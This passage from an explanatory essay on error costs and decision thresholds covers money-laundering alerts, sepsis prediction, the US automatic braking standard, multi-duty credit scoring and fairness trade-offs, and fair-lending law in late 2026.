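| 1% | 90,000 | 198,000 | 31.3% |
| 10% | 900,000 | 180,000 | 83.3% |

To reach 50% precision at the lowest base rate without losing recall, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.09%.

Whether a precision of 4.3% is acceptable depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. If a miss costs 10 times as much, the system's errors cost 209,800 units, with 199,800 from false alarms and 10,000 from the 1,000 misses. Flagging nothing would cost only 100,000. At a ratio of 25, the system costs 224,800 and flagging nothing costs 250,000, so the system is slightly better. A bank that accepted the ratio of 10 would therefore have set its threshold too low. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.091, every flagged payment has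 at least a 9.1% chance of being laundering, so precision should not fall below 9.1%.

### Where the prices come from

The law rarely sets these prices, so firms set them, usually based on what each error would cost them. Bhatt and Sharma (2026) write in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* that the true costs are rarely observable in practice. The costs their formula is meant to capture are regulatory penalties, damage to reputation, compliance costs and the burden of investigations, all of which fall on the firm.

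Suppose a false alarm costs a bank €40 in staff time and a missed case costs it €1,000 on average in fines. The cost ratio is 25 and the threshold is 40 / 1,040, or 0.038. Each false alarm also delays a payment, which costs the customer €100. If the bank counted that cost, the threshold would rise to 140 / 1,140, or 0.12. Counting the harm to victims of the underlying crime would lower it again, perhaps by a lot. A supervisor could also roughly halve the bank's original threshold indirectly, by doubling its fines.

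A bank that can't settle on a ratio can still avoid a very bad choice. Varshney describes a machine-learning version of the engineer's safety margin, which measures how far each model falls short of the best one for each possible state of the world, then picks the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. The same calculation works when the bank is uncertain how heavily to weigh each error. The counts below are invented.

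| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 25 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Middle | 25 | 420 | 670 | 1,045 | 70 |
| Low | 20 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 | 100 |

The middle threshold never gives the lowest loss, but its loss is at most 70 units above that of the best threshold. This result depends on which ratios the bank considers possible, so someone still has to justify that range.

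### Limited review capacity

Many firms set the threshold according to how many analysts they have. Bhatt and Sharma, citing industry research by Oztas and colleagues (2024), say that firms tune thresholds to manage the volume of alerts. If a bank's staff can examine 20,000 of its 10 million payments, they examine the 20,000 with the highest scores, or the top 0.2%. If the number of payments doubles and the staff stays the same size, they examine the top 0.1%. A payment that would have reached an analyst last year may now go through, although neither the duty to report nor the harm from laundering has changed.

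The bank can still use the cost rule to check whether it has enough analysts. Suppose the first payment they don't have time to examine scores about 0.2. At a ratio of 25, examining it would save 0.2 × 25 = 5 units on average, at an expected cost of 0.8 for a false alarm. The bank's own cost ratio therefore implies that it should hire more analysts.

By the same rule, reviewers may be checking too many cases. In the Norwegian insurance study, only about one review in 1,000 would have found laundering. Such reviews are worthwhile only if missing a case is around 1,000 times as bad as doing a needless review, or if the fraud found along the way pays for the work.

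### Fixed thresholds and Bitcoin transactions

A bank can't rely on a good threshold indefinitely. Bhatt and Sharma tested how much is lost by carrying a threshold forward, using public data from the blockchain analytics firm Elliptic. They removed the transactions that Elliptic couldn't classify, which left 46,564, of which 9.8% were labelled "illicit". The labels come partly from Elliptic's own rules of thumb, so they share some of the weaknesses of bank reports. The data fall into 49 consecutive periods, and the illicit share dropped from 14.3% in the first ten periods to 5.3% in the last nine.

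Their main model was a logistic regression with 165 features. They first trained it on a random 70% of transactions and tested it on the rest, which is the usual way. They then trained it on the first 34 periods and tested it on the later ones, as a firm would have to.

| Measure | Random test | Forward test |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.89 |
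| Precision among the 1% of transactions with the highest scores | 82% | 43% |

The first measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect model scores 1. Illicit transactions became rarer, which lowers precision and explains part of the fall in this measure. But the AUC, which the base rate doesn't affect, also fell, so the model had also become worse at ranking transactions.

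In a third test, Bhatt and Sharma retrained the model for each period on the periods just before it. They chose the threshold τ that minimised the loss on the training data:

L(τ) = C_FN × FN(τ) + C_FP × FP(τ)

where FN(τ) and FP(τ) are the numbers of misses and false alarms at that threshold. They then applied it to the next period and compared the loss with that of an "oracle", the threshold that would have been best for that period in hindsight. With a cost ratio of 10, the loss was on average 1.97 times the oracle's, and with a ratio of 25 it was 2.23 times.

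These averages give every period the same weight, including quiet ones in which a few extra errors can double a small loss. Measured over all periods together, the losses were 1.51 and 1.75 times the oracle's. These lower figures are better estimates of how much an outdated threshold adds to a firm's losses, but they are probably still too high. The oracle's threshold is set using the correct answers for each period, so it benefits from chance patterns in them. Its losses would be somewhat lower than those of any real threshold even if nothing had changed.

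### Shifting base rates and miscalibrated scores

With calibrated scores, the best threshold is 0.091 or 0.038 whatever the base rate. When the harm becomes rarer, the scores should fall but the threshold should not change. Bhatt and Sharma, however, attribute the instability of the best threshold to changes in the base rate and in the distribution of scores.

Elkan proved how far the scores should move if the base rate changes from b to b′ and nothing else does. The result is easiest to state in odds, which are p / (1 − p):

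new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

When 14.3% of Bitcoin transactions were illicit, a transaction with a correct score of 0.20 had odds of 0.25. Once the illicit share has fallen to 5.3%, the same transaction has odds of about 0.084 and a correct score of 0.077. At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 0.091, so a firm should have flagged the transaction in the early periods but not in the late ones. A firm that kept the old scores could get the same result by raising its threshold to 0.23.

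Bhatt and Sharma describe the opposite. They report that the best threshold fell when the base rate dropped sharply, and they attribute this to false positives becoming more costly relative to misses. But more costly false positives would call for a higher threshold. Their figures don't support a strong link between the threshold and the base rate either. At a ratio of 10, the average threshold was 0.19 in the third of periods with the fewest illicit transactions and 0.21 in the third with the most. Losses were closest to the oracle's in the periods with the fewest illicit transactions, although they report in a summary table that these periods did worse.

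There is good evidence that the scores were miscalibrated. The thresholds that worked best on the training data averaged 0.20 and 0.085, more than twice the best thresholds for calibrated scores. In a typical training window, then, fewer than one in 11 transactions scoring between 0.091 and 0.20 were illicit, so the model overstated their risk.

A constant overstatement would do no harm, because a threshold tuned on the same scores corrects for it. Elkan recommends this kind of tuning for models that rank cases well but give unreliable probabilities. The relationship between score and risk must have differed between the training data and the next period to produce the losses that Bhatt and Sharma found. Criminals may have changed their behaviour, or the model may have fitted its training cases too closely, so that a score of 0.20 corresponded to a different risk in new cases. This shifting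 miscalibration probably explains much of the gap, but the study can't show how much because it doesn't measure calibration or separate these causes from the oracle's advantage of hindsight.

Bhatt and Sharma tried what they call recalibration, in which they kept the model and chose a new threshold using only the most recent two, three, five or seven periods. At a ratio of 10, the best version reduced the average loss from 202 to 197, compared with 134 for the oracle. At a ratio of 25, every version increased the loss, probably because a few recent periods contain too few illicit cases to choose a threshold reliably. But in statistics, recalibration usually means correcting the scores so that 20% of the cases scored at 20% are again illicit, and moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. A more direct test would correct the scores using recent data, apply the thresholds of 0.091 and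 0.038, and compare the losses. This would still require recent labels, which a bank may wait months to get.

A better model helped more than a new threshold did. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reduced the average loss in the third test by 44% at a ratio of 10 and by 24% at a ratio of 25. Its losses were still 3.67 and 7.58 times its own oracle's. These multiples were much higher than the logistic regression's because the oracle's loss fell by a larger percentage than the model's. Bhatt and Sharma take the higher multiples as a warning about fixed thresholds. But a firm that used the multiple to choose its model would pick the logistic regression, which had the higher average loss.

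Their advice to supervisors is sound even if their explanation is doubtful. They suggest testing models on data from later periods than the training data, and treating the threshold as a decision the firm has to revisit. Supervisors could also ask for calibration figures from each period, which would show whether the scores or the threshold needed attention.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so hospitals have reason to set a low warning threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records.

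The first version did worse in outside testing than Epic had claimed. A team at Michigan Medicine tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In results published in 2021, it ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's fact sheet. The researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This also matters for pricing errors, because a correct alert saves nobody if treatment has already started. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

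Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version uses decision trees instead of a regression with fixed weights, and trains on each hospital's own patients. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. It was clearly better than the first version, but precision was still low and the number of alerts high. The health-technology journalist Vaidya reports that Epic responded to a recent meta-analysis of its prediction tools by pointing to the second version and saying that most of the included studies covered first-generation models.

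The number of false alarms depends on what the researcher counts, just as the number of speeding offences depended on what the West Point programmers counted. The model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay, so false alarms can be counted per stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the model's second version both ways.

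| Unit | AUC | Precision | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | about 6 |
| Single prediction | 0.62 | about 4% | about 24 |

If a hospital bought the model because of the results in the first row, its nurses would experience the results in the second. Under the cost rule, 24 false alerts for each true one would be worth accepting if an early warning often saved a life and a false alert took a minute to dismiss. But the rule assumes that each false alert does the same harm however many there are. Hospital staff who see too many false alerts start to ignore alerts, including the true ones. Each extra false alert then also makes the next true alert less useful, so the best threshold is higher than the formula indicates.

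Epic lets its customers set the alert threshold for its sepsis model. When a study found the model's alerts less timely than other methods, Epic replied that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most hospitals use, and that a lower one would give earlier warnings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The reply is fair, but a lower threshold would also produce more false alerts. A hospital needs data from its own wards on how early the alerts come and how many are false at the threshold it intends to use.

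The four-system study recommends such local checks and also advises hospitals to silence some alerts. If a patient's score stays high for ten hours, for example, a hospital could alert the nurse once and then mute the warning for the rest of the shift. The nurse would get nine fewer alerts, without any change to the model or its threshold. But a nurse who rightly dismisses the first alert would get no warning if the patient deteriorates later in the shift.

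### The American standard for automatic braking

Regulators can limit both kinds of error themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, did so in 2024 for automatic emergency braking. These systems detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver hasn't braked, or hasn't braked hard enough. A false negative is a crash that the system could have prevented. A false positive is hard braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end crash.

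Under NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy in a series of track tests, some of them in the dark. Manufacturers asked for repeated attempts, but NHTSA refused to allow any failures because the track conditions are ideal. Two further tests check for false positives. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars in the neighbouring lanes, 4.5 metres apart. In both, the system may add no more than 0.25g to any braking by the driver, enough to slow the car by about 9 km/h in one second.

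Setting the limit itself required judging how harmful light braking is. Consumer Reports, which tests consumer products, wanted a limit of zero because braking of 0.25g is noticeable to passengers and could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

Carmakers and suppliers objected that two test scenarios reveal little about false braking on real roads, and that a manufacturer could program a car to pass them. NHTSA agreed that the tests are only a baseline, but kept them because they cover known weaknesses of earlier sensors. It warned that a car with excessive false braking might count as defective even if it passed.

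The objection is strong because the base rate is so low. Suppose a car passes a million harmless objects a year, such as parked cars and road signs, and brakes wrongly for one in a million. Its driver would experience about one false emergency stop a year. A tester would need the car to pass about three million harmless objects without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. Records from cars on the road could supply that much data. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever the system cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, but left this out of the standard. Volkswagen had argued that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current cars can't store.

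The agency also put a monetary value on misses. It estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, for $354 million in software and hardware, and it valued a life at $11.6 million. A bank has no comparable official figure for missed laundering. But even the agency put no price on false positives. The $354 million doesn't include any crashes caused by unnecessary braking, which the agency left to two track tests.

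New cars do not yet have to meet the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026, litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when the standard would take effect and in what form. On 24 November, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 because, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 model-year cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk. NHTSA has also asked the public for data on how often cars brake for no reason and how dangerous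 that is.

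## Several duties in one credit score

NHTSA had only crashes to prevent, but a lender has to consider several kinds of harm. Approving a loan can weaken the bank or leave the borrower with debt she can't repay, and refusing it can deny credit to someone who would have repaid comfortably. Many lenders still start from a single number, the applicant's probability of default.

### The duties in a lending decision

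Banks lend out money that belongs largely to their depositors, so banking law requires them to control their credit losses. This duty of sound lending protects depositors and the financial system. According to the preamble in the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, the EU's consumer credit directive leaves that duty in place and adds a separate duty to check each consumer's creditworthiness.

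The second duty protects the borrower. In the European Union, Article 18 requires lenders to consider her income and expenses, and forbids them to rely only on her credit history or to use social networks as a source. Lenders also bear some of the cost of a careless assessment, because they can't cancel a loan or worsen its terms on the ground that they assessed the borrower wrongly, unless she knowingly hid or falsified information.

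The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) also forbids credit conditions that discriminate by nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include sex, race, age, disability and "property". Almost every lender asks what an applicant owns, so lenders depend on the article's exception for different conditions "duly justified by objective criteria". A lender would presumably offer its default score as such a criterion. The article doesn't specify whether a score that predicts well is still justified if it excludes far more people from one group than from another.

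Access to credit has the weakest legal protection of these interests. According to the directive's preamble, a lender may refuse credit even after a positive assessment, so nobody has a right to credit. The law protects access mainly by banning discrimination.

The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, but it takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. On 1 October, the European Commission gave 16 countries, including France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland, two months to finish, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reports that Spain had not passed its reform by 20 November. Consumers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so borrowers in countries without the new laws still depend on older national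 rules.

### Borrowers who repay and are still harmed

Predicting default directly supports sound lending, because defaults cause the bank's losses. It also gives borrowers some protection, since people who default usually face fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit record, but it doesn't identify borrowers who would repay in full and still be harmed.

Suppose a woman takes home €1,800 a month. Rent and bills cost her €850, food and travel €550, and an existing loan €150, which leaves €250. A new loan costs €300 a month for a year. She covers the missing €50 by turning off the heating and, later, by borrowing from her sister. She pays every instalment on time. The lender records her as a good borrower, and a model trained on its records will approve more people like her.

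The law contributes to this gap. Article 18 gives its purpose as preventing over-indebtedness, but the condition for granting a loan is that the borrower will probably meet her obligations under the agreement, which she did. A lender that reads only the condition will think a default score is enough. The preamble distinguishes a consumer's ability to repay from her "propensity" to repay. A default label mixes the two, so it misses people with little ability who repay anyway because they dread falling behind. It can also wrongly flag people with plenty of money who miss payments after moving house or disputing a bill.

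Collateral, property that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay, widens the gap further. The preamble allows lenders to consider it. Collateral reduces the bank's loss, but a borrower who loses the car she drives to work is worse off than if the bank had refused her the loan.

A lender that maximises profit will accept riskier borrowers when it charges more, although the higher price makes the debt harder to repay. If it earns €500 when a borrower repays and loses €3,000 when she defaults, its break-even default risk under the cost rule is 500 / 3,500, or 14.3%. If it doubles its charges and earns €1,000, the break-even risk rises to 25%. Interest caps, which the preamble encourages, limit this effect from outside the model.

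A lender could predict hardship separately, but hardship labels are harder to obtain than records of default. Possible signs include missed rent, a permanent overdraft and a new loan taken out soon after the first. A bank can observe some of these for its own current-account customers, but few for other borrowers. However, it can subtract essential spending and instalments from income, as in the example. This calculation needs no training data and would have revealed the €50 shortfall before the woman signed.

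### Four ways to combine the duties

Suppose six people apply for the same one-year loan. The lender earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €3,000 on a default, so its expected profit is 500 × (1 − d) − 3,000 × d, where d is the default risk. The hardship risk, h, is the chance that the loan leaves the borrower unable to pay for essentials, whether or not she repays. Assume the lender knows both risks exactly.

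| Applicant | Group | Default risk (d) | Hardship risk (h) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2% | 5% | €430 |
| 2 | A | 4% | 30% | €360 |
| 3 | A | 6% | 10% | €290 |
| 4 | B | 8% | 10% | €220 |
| 5 | B | 10% | 25% | €150 |
| 6 | B | 16% | 15% | −€60 |

A lender that considers only default approves everyone except applicant 6. To include the other duties, let P be the total expected profit, H the expected number of hardship cases and G the gap between the two groups' approval rates.

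**Weighted sum.** The lender puts a price on each duty and maximises

P − λH − μG

If λ is €1,000 per hardship case and μ is €600 for a gap of 100 percentage points, the best choice is to approve applicants 1, 3, 4 and 5. After the charge for hardship, applicant 2 is worth €60 to the lender and applicant 5 is worth −€100. The lender still refuses applicant 2 and approves applicant 5, because doing so closes the gap between the groups. If μ were zero, it would approve applicant 2 and refuse applicant 5. If μ stays at €600 and λ doubles to €2,000, only applicants 1 and 4 get a loan.

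**One objective with limits on the others.** The lender maximises profit but stays within fixed bounds:

maximise P, subject to H ≤ 0.45 and G ≤ 1/3

The lender now approves applicants 1, 2 and 4. It rejects applicant 3, who has a third of applicant 2's hardship risk but would earn it €70 less. Since the limit applies to the total, the lender can use most of it on one risky and profitable borrower. Relaxing the limit from 0.45 to 0.50 would let the lender approve applicants 1, 3, 4 and 5 and earn €80 more. Keeping the limit therefore costs it €80 and avoids 0.05 hardship cases, or €1,600 per case.

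**Ranking.** The lender orders the duties and lets a lower one decide only between choices that are equally good on all the higher ones:

minimise f₁; among the best choices, minimise f₂; then f₃; and so on

Suppose f₁ counts loans to people with a hardship risk above 15%, f₂ counts loans with an expected loss, f₃ measures the gap between groups, and the last step maximizes profit. The lender then approves only applicants 1 and 4. It refuses applicant 3, who is a good risk by every measure, because group B has no second acceptable applicant to match. If f₁ were the total amount of hardship instead, the lender would refuse everybody, because only that would guarantee it causes no hardship.

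**Separate models with a decision rule.** One model predicts default, another predicts hardship, and a written rule combines them:

approve if d ≤ 14.3% and h ≤ 15%

This rule approves applicants 1, 3 and 4. Applicants 2 and 5 pass the first test and fail the second, so the lender can offer them a smaller loan or a longer term. The rule doesn't mention groups, so the lender has to check each group's approval rate afterwards.

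| Method | Approved | Expected profit | Expected hardship cases | Approval rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | €1,450 | 0.80 | 100%, 67% |
| Weighted sum | 1, 3, 4, 5 | €1,090 | 0.50 | 67%, 67% |
| Limits | 1, 2, 4 | €1,010 | 0.45 | 67%, 33% |
| Ranking | 1, 4 | €650 | 0.15 | 33%, 33% |
| Separate models | 1, 3, 4 | €940 | 0.25 | 67%, 33% |

Only applicants 1 and 4 get a loan under every method. Engineers can also build the first three methods into training, using average losses instead of profit and hardship.

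### Who chooses the weights

The lender or its vendor chooses most of these numbers. A lender that leaves hardship out of its model has chosen a weight of zero for it. Governments can make some of these choices. The directive's preamble lets member states limit the size of a loan relative to income or property value, and such a limit works like a bound in the second method. Courts could set weights through the damages they award, but over-indebted borrowers seldom sue.

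Article 18 applies to each consumer, so a lender can't defend a harmful loan to applicant 2 by pointing to other borrowers who are doing well. An objective that uses a weighted sum or limits total hardship is therefore a poor match for the duty. A limit on each applicant's hardship risk fits better.

Separate models also make it easier to give reasons. A consumer whose assessment involves automated processing has a right to a clear explanation of its logic and risks. She can see what to change from "You would probably repay, but you would be €50 short each month", but not from a combined score of 0.61. However, an applicant must pass both tests, and either can produce a wrong result. If each wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants, independently of the other, the lender turns away 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of them. Staff could catch some of these errors by reviewing people who fail only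 one test.

### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Instead of comparing groups by the approval gap, a lender might want its mistakes to fall equally on both. Suppose a classifier flags applicants as likely to default, and the lender wants it to have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate (the share of future defaulters it fails to flag) in both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect classifier can't meet all three requirements if the groups have different base rates of default.

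The proof only requires counting. Take N applicants with base rate b, and write M for the miss rate and V for the precision.

1. The number who would default is bN.
2. The classifier flags (1 − M)bN of them.
3. These make up a share V of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − M)bN × (1 − V)/V.
4. The number who would repay is (1 − b)N.

Dividing the third quantity by the fourth gives the false-positive rate:

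F = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − V) / V] × (1 − M)

If the precision V and the miss rate M are the same for both groups, the false-positive rate F depends only on the base rate b. With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 30%, the last two factors multiply to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The false-positive rate must then be 7.5% for a group with a base rate of 30%, and 1.9% for a group with a base rate of 10%.

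| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 600 |
| Would default, flagged | 140 | 420 |
| Would repay | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Would repay, flagged | 35 | 105 |
| False-positive rate | 1.9% | 7.5% |

A reliable payer in group B is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The lender can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. If it raises group A's rate to 7.5% and keeps the miss rates equal, it wrongly flags 135 people in that group instead of 35, and precision there falls to 51%. If it lowers group B's rate to 1.9% and keeps precision at 80%, it must miss about 82% of group B's defaulters.

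Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration within each group, plus equal average scores for defaulters across the groups and equal average scores for people who repay. Call those two averages y and x. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal its base rate, so (1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to

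x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

The left side is the same for both groups and the right side differs, so the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction.

Neither result establishes which measure a lender should give up or proves that a particular gap is unavoidable. A more accurate model shrinks the gap. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 10%, the same base rates give false-positive rates of 2.0% and 0.5%. The base rates also come from recorded defaults. If group B defaults more often because lenders have charged it higher interest, or if its records contain more errors, the formula carries those problems into the false-positive rate.

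### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The usual reply to the impossibility result is that it constrains every model but still leaves a choice among them. Engineers who retrain a model with different random starting values, or slightly different features, often get almost the same accuracy but quite different decisions about individuals. Suppose a second model catches the same defaulters as the one in the table but wrongly flags 60 people in group A and 80 in group B. The total is still 140 false flags, so its accuracy is identical. The false-positive rates are now 3.3% and 5.7%, and the gap has fallen from 5.6 percentage points to 2.4. As the formula requires, precision is no longer equal, at 70% in group A and 84% in group B. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model.

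This matters in American law because of disparate impact, the principle that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. Under the traditional test, a challenger first shows the unequal effect. If the lender then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served that need. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that equally accurate alternatives almost always exist, and that the law should therefore require lenders to make a reasonable search for them before using a model. Lenders can search much more easily than the people they refuse, because they have the data and can retrain the model.

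Deciding when an alternative is really less discriminatory is harder. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) warns that a comparison is unreliable without fresh data, and concludes that a definition can't be purely numerical and has to include a standard of reasonableness. In the table's sample, with 1,800 reliable payers in one group and 1,400 in the other, the measured gap in false-positive rates has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A lender that trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap therefore chooses partly by luck, and should expect a wider gap among new applicants.

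A lender also can't retrain for ever, so *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a stopping rule. As the lender trains more models, the rule calculates an upper limit on how much further improvement the search is likely to bring, and the lender can stop once that limit is low enough. The lender could show the calculation to a court as evidence of good faith. The guarantee covers only the kind of search the lender ran, so retraining the same model 1,000 times doesn't show what better income data would have achieved. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a stricter check for simple linear models in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. It either produces a less discriminatory model that meets the lender's performance requirements or proves that no linear model does.

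Another approach tests the lender's existing model. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) sets out a formal test that starts by assuming the model is fair, along with a way to find the variables responsible if it isn't. This assumption favours the lender because a small sample makes the test more likely to miss an unfair model, whereas Coston's test withholds a pass when there is too little data to decide. A supervisor should therefore ask how large a gap the 2022 test could have detected.

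The hardest disputes concern fairer alternatives that are slightly less accurate. Upstart, an American online lender that uses machine learning, let an independent monitor examine its model for discrimination. The monitor published four reports, but it and Upstart ended up disagreeing about how much accuracy a fairer model could lose and still count as a workable alternative. More computing power can't settle that disagreement, because it is again about how much weight to give accuracy and fairness.

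### Measured costs of reducing disparities

Several studies have found that lenders and public bodies can reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. The strongest result comes from *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021), which covered programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each programme had room for a limited number of people. The researchers adjusted the cut-off for each group so that the programme reached a similar share of each group's people in need, and accuracy hardly changed.

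Swapping a few people near a cut-off should lose few correct choices, because people just above and just below it have similar scores. If a programme with 500 places replaces 20 people who each have a 40% chance of needing help with 20 who each have a 38% chance, it loses 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 correct choices on average. The loss per swap grows as the programme moves further from the original cut-off.

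The result may not apply to lending. The programmes offered help, and their managers could use a different cut-off for each group, but an American lender could not lawfully set different cut-offs by race. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar and Hines (2022) argue more generally that research on fair machine learning often leaves out the legal and practical constraints specific to lending.

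Evidence from credit is fairly encouraging. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2022), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared methods on real lending data and found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level while giving up relatively little profit. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, reported in 2023 that automated searches produced better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the older practice of removing suspect variables one at a time.

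However, greater accuracy does not by itself bring greater equality. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared older and newer statistical models for predicting default on American mortgages. The newer models were more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change.

These findings are compatible if most lenders have never tried to reduce disparities. A model that engineers chose for accuracy alone probably has close variants that are about as accurate and less unequal, so the first reductions in disparity lower accuracy only slightly. After those, each further reduction lowers accuracy more, and full equality on several measures at once is impossible for the reason Chouldechova gave. Studies that report a negligible loss of accuracy have usually measured the first reductions.

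### American credit discrimination law in late 2026

Federal regulators no longer require American lenders to look for these improvements under the main credit discrimination law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through a set of rules called Regulation B. For decades those rules recognised disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a new rule that appeared on 22 April and took effect on 21 July, states that the Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability.

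The bureau had never taken that position before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

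Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but it is hard to prove against a credit score. A model trained only to predict default, without applicants' race, has no intent to discriminate, and its developers may have none either. The unequal false-positive rates in the table above would not alone give the bureau a case.

The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, indicates that this was the second such suit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the Act, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,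 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the CFPB's rule doesn't change that Act. States also have their own laws. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender may therefore have to justify a disparity caused by its mortgage model in New Jersey, even though federal regulators would ignore the same disparity in its car loans.

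On 3 September, the Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's trade group, sued to block the New Jersey rule. It says the rule requires a lender to prove that no less discriminatory method exists, whereas federal law requires the challenger to prove that one does. If so, the burden is heavy, because a lender can hardly rule out every possible model. It could realistically offer at most a record of a thorough search, perhaps with a stopping rule like the one described above, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

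The association also argues that lenders could safely avoid liability only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. In the loan example, the lender using the weighted sum made this kind of choice when it refused applicant 2 and accepted applicant 5 because of their groups. The argument is weaker against a lender that compares two finished models that don't use race and picks the one with the smaller gap, because every applicant then faces the same formula. But the lender did consider race when it chose between the models, and American courts have not settled whether that is allowed.

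## Illegal and harmful content on information platforms

Unlike a lender, which eventually learns which borrowers repaid, a platform seldom learns whether a post it removed was illegal, because very few removals reach a court. It still has to decide quickly on millions of posts, and the law protects both the people a post might harm and the person who wrote it.

### Two goals in one law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) aims to reduce illegal content and to protect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Article 3 defines illegal content as anything that breaches EU law or a member state's law, rather than listing what is illegal. A post can therefore be illegal in one country and lawful in another.

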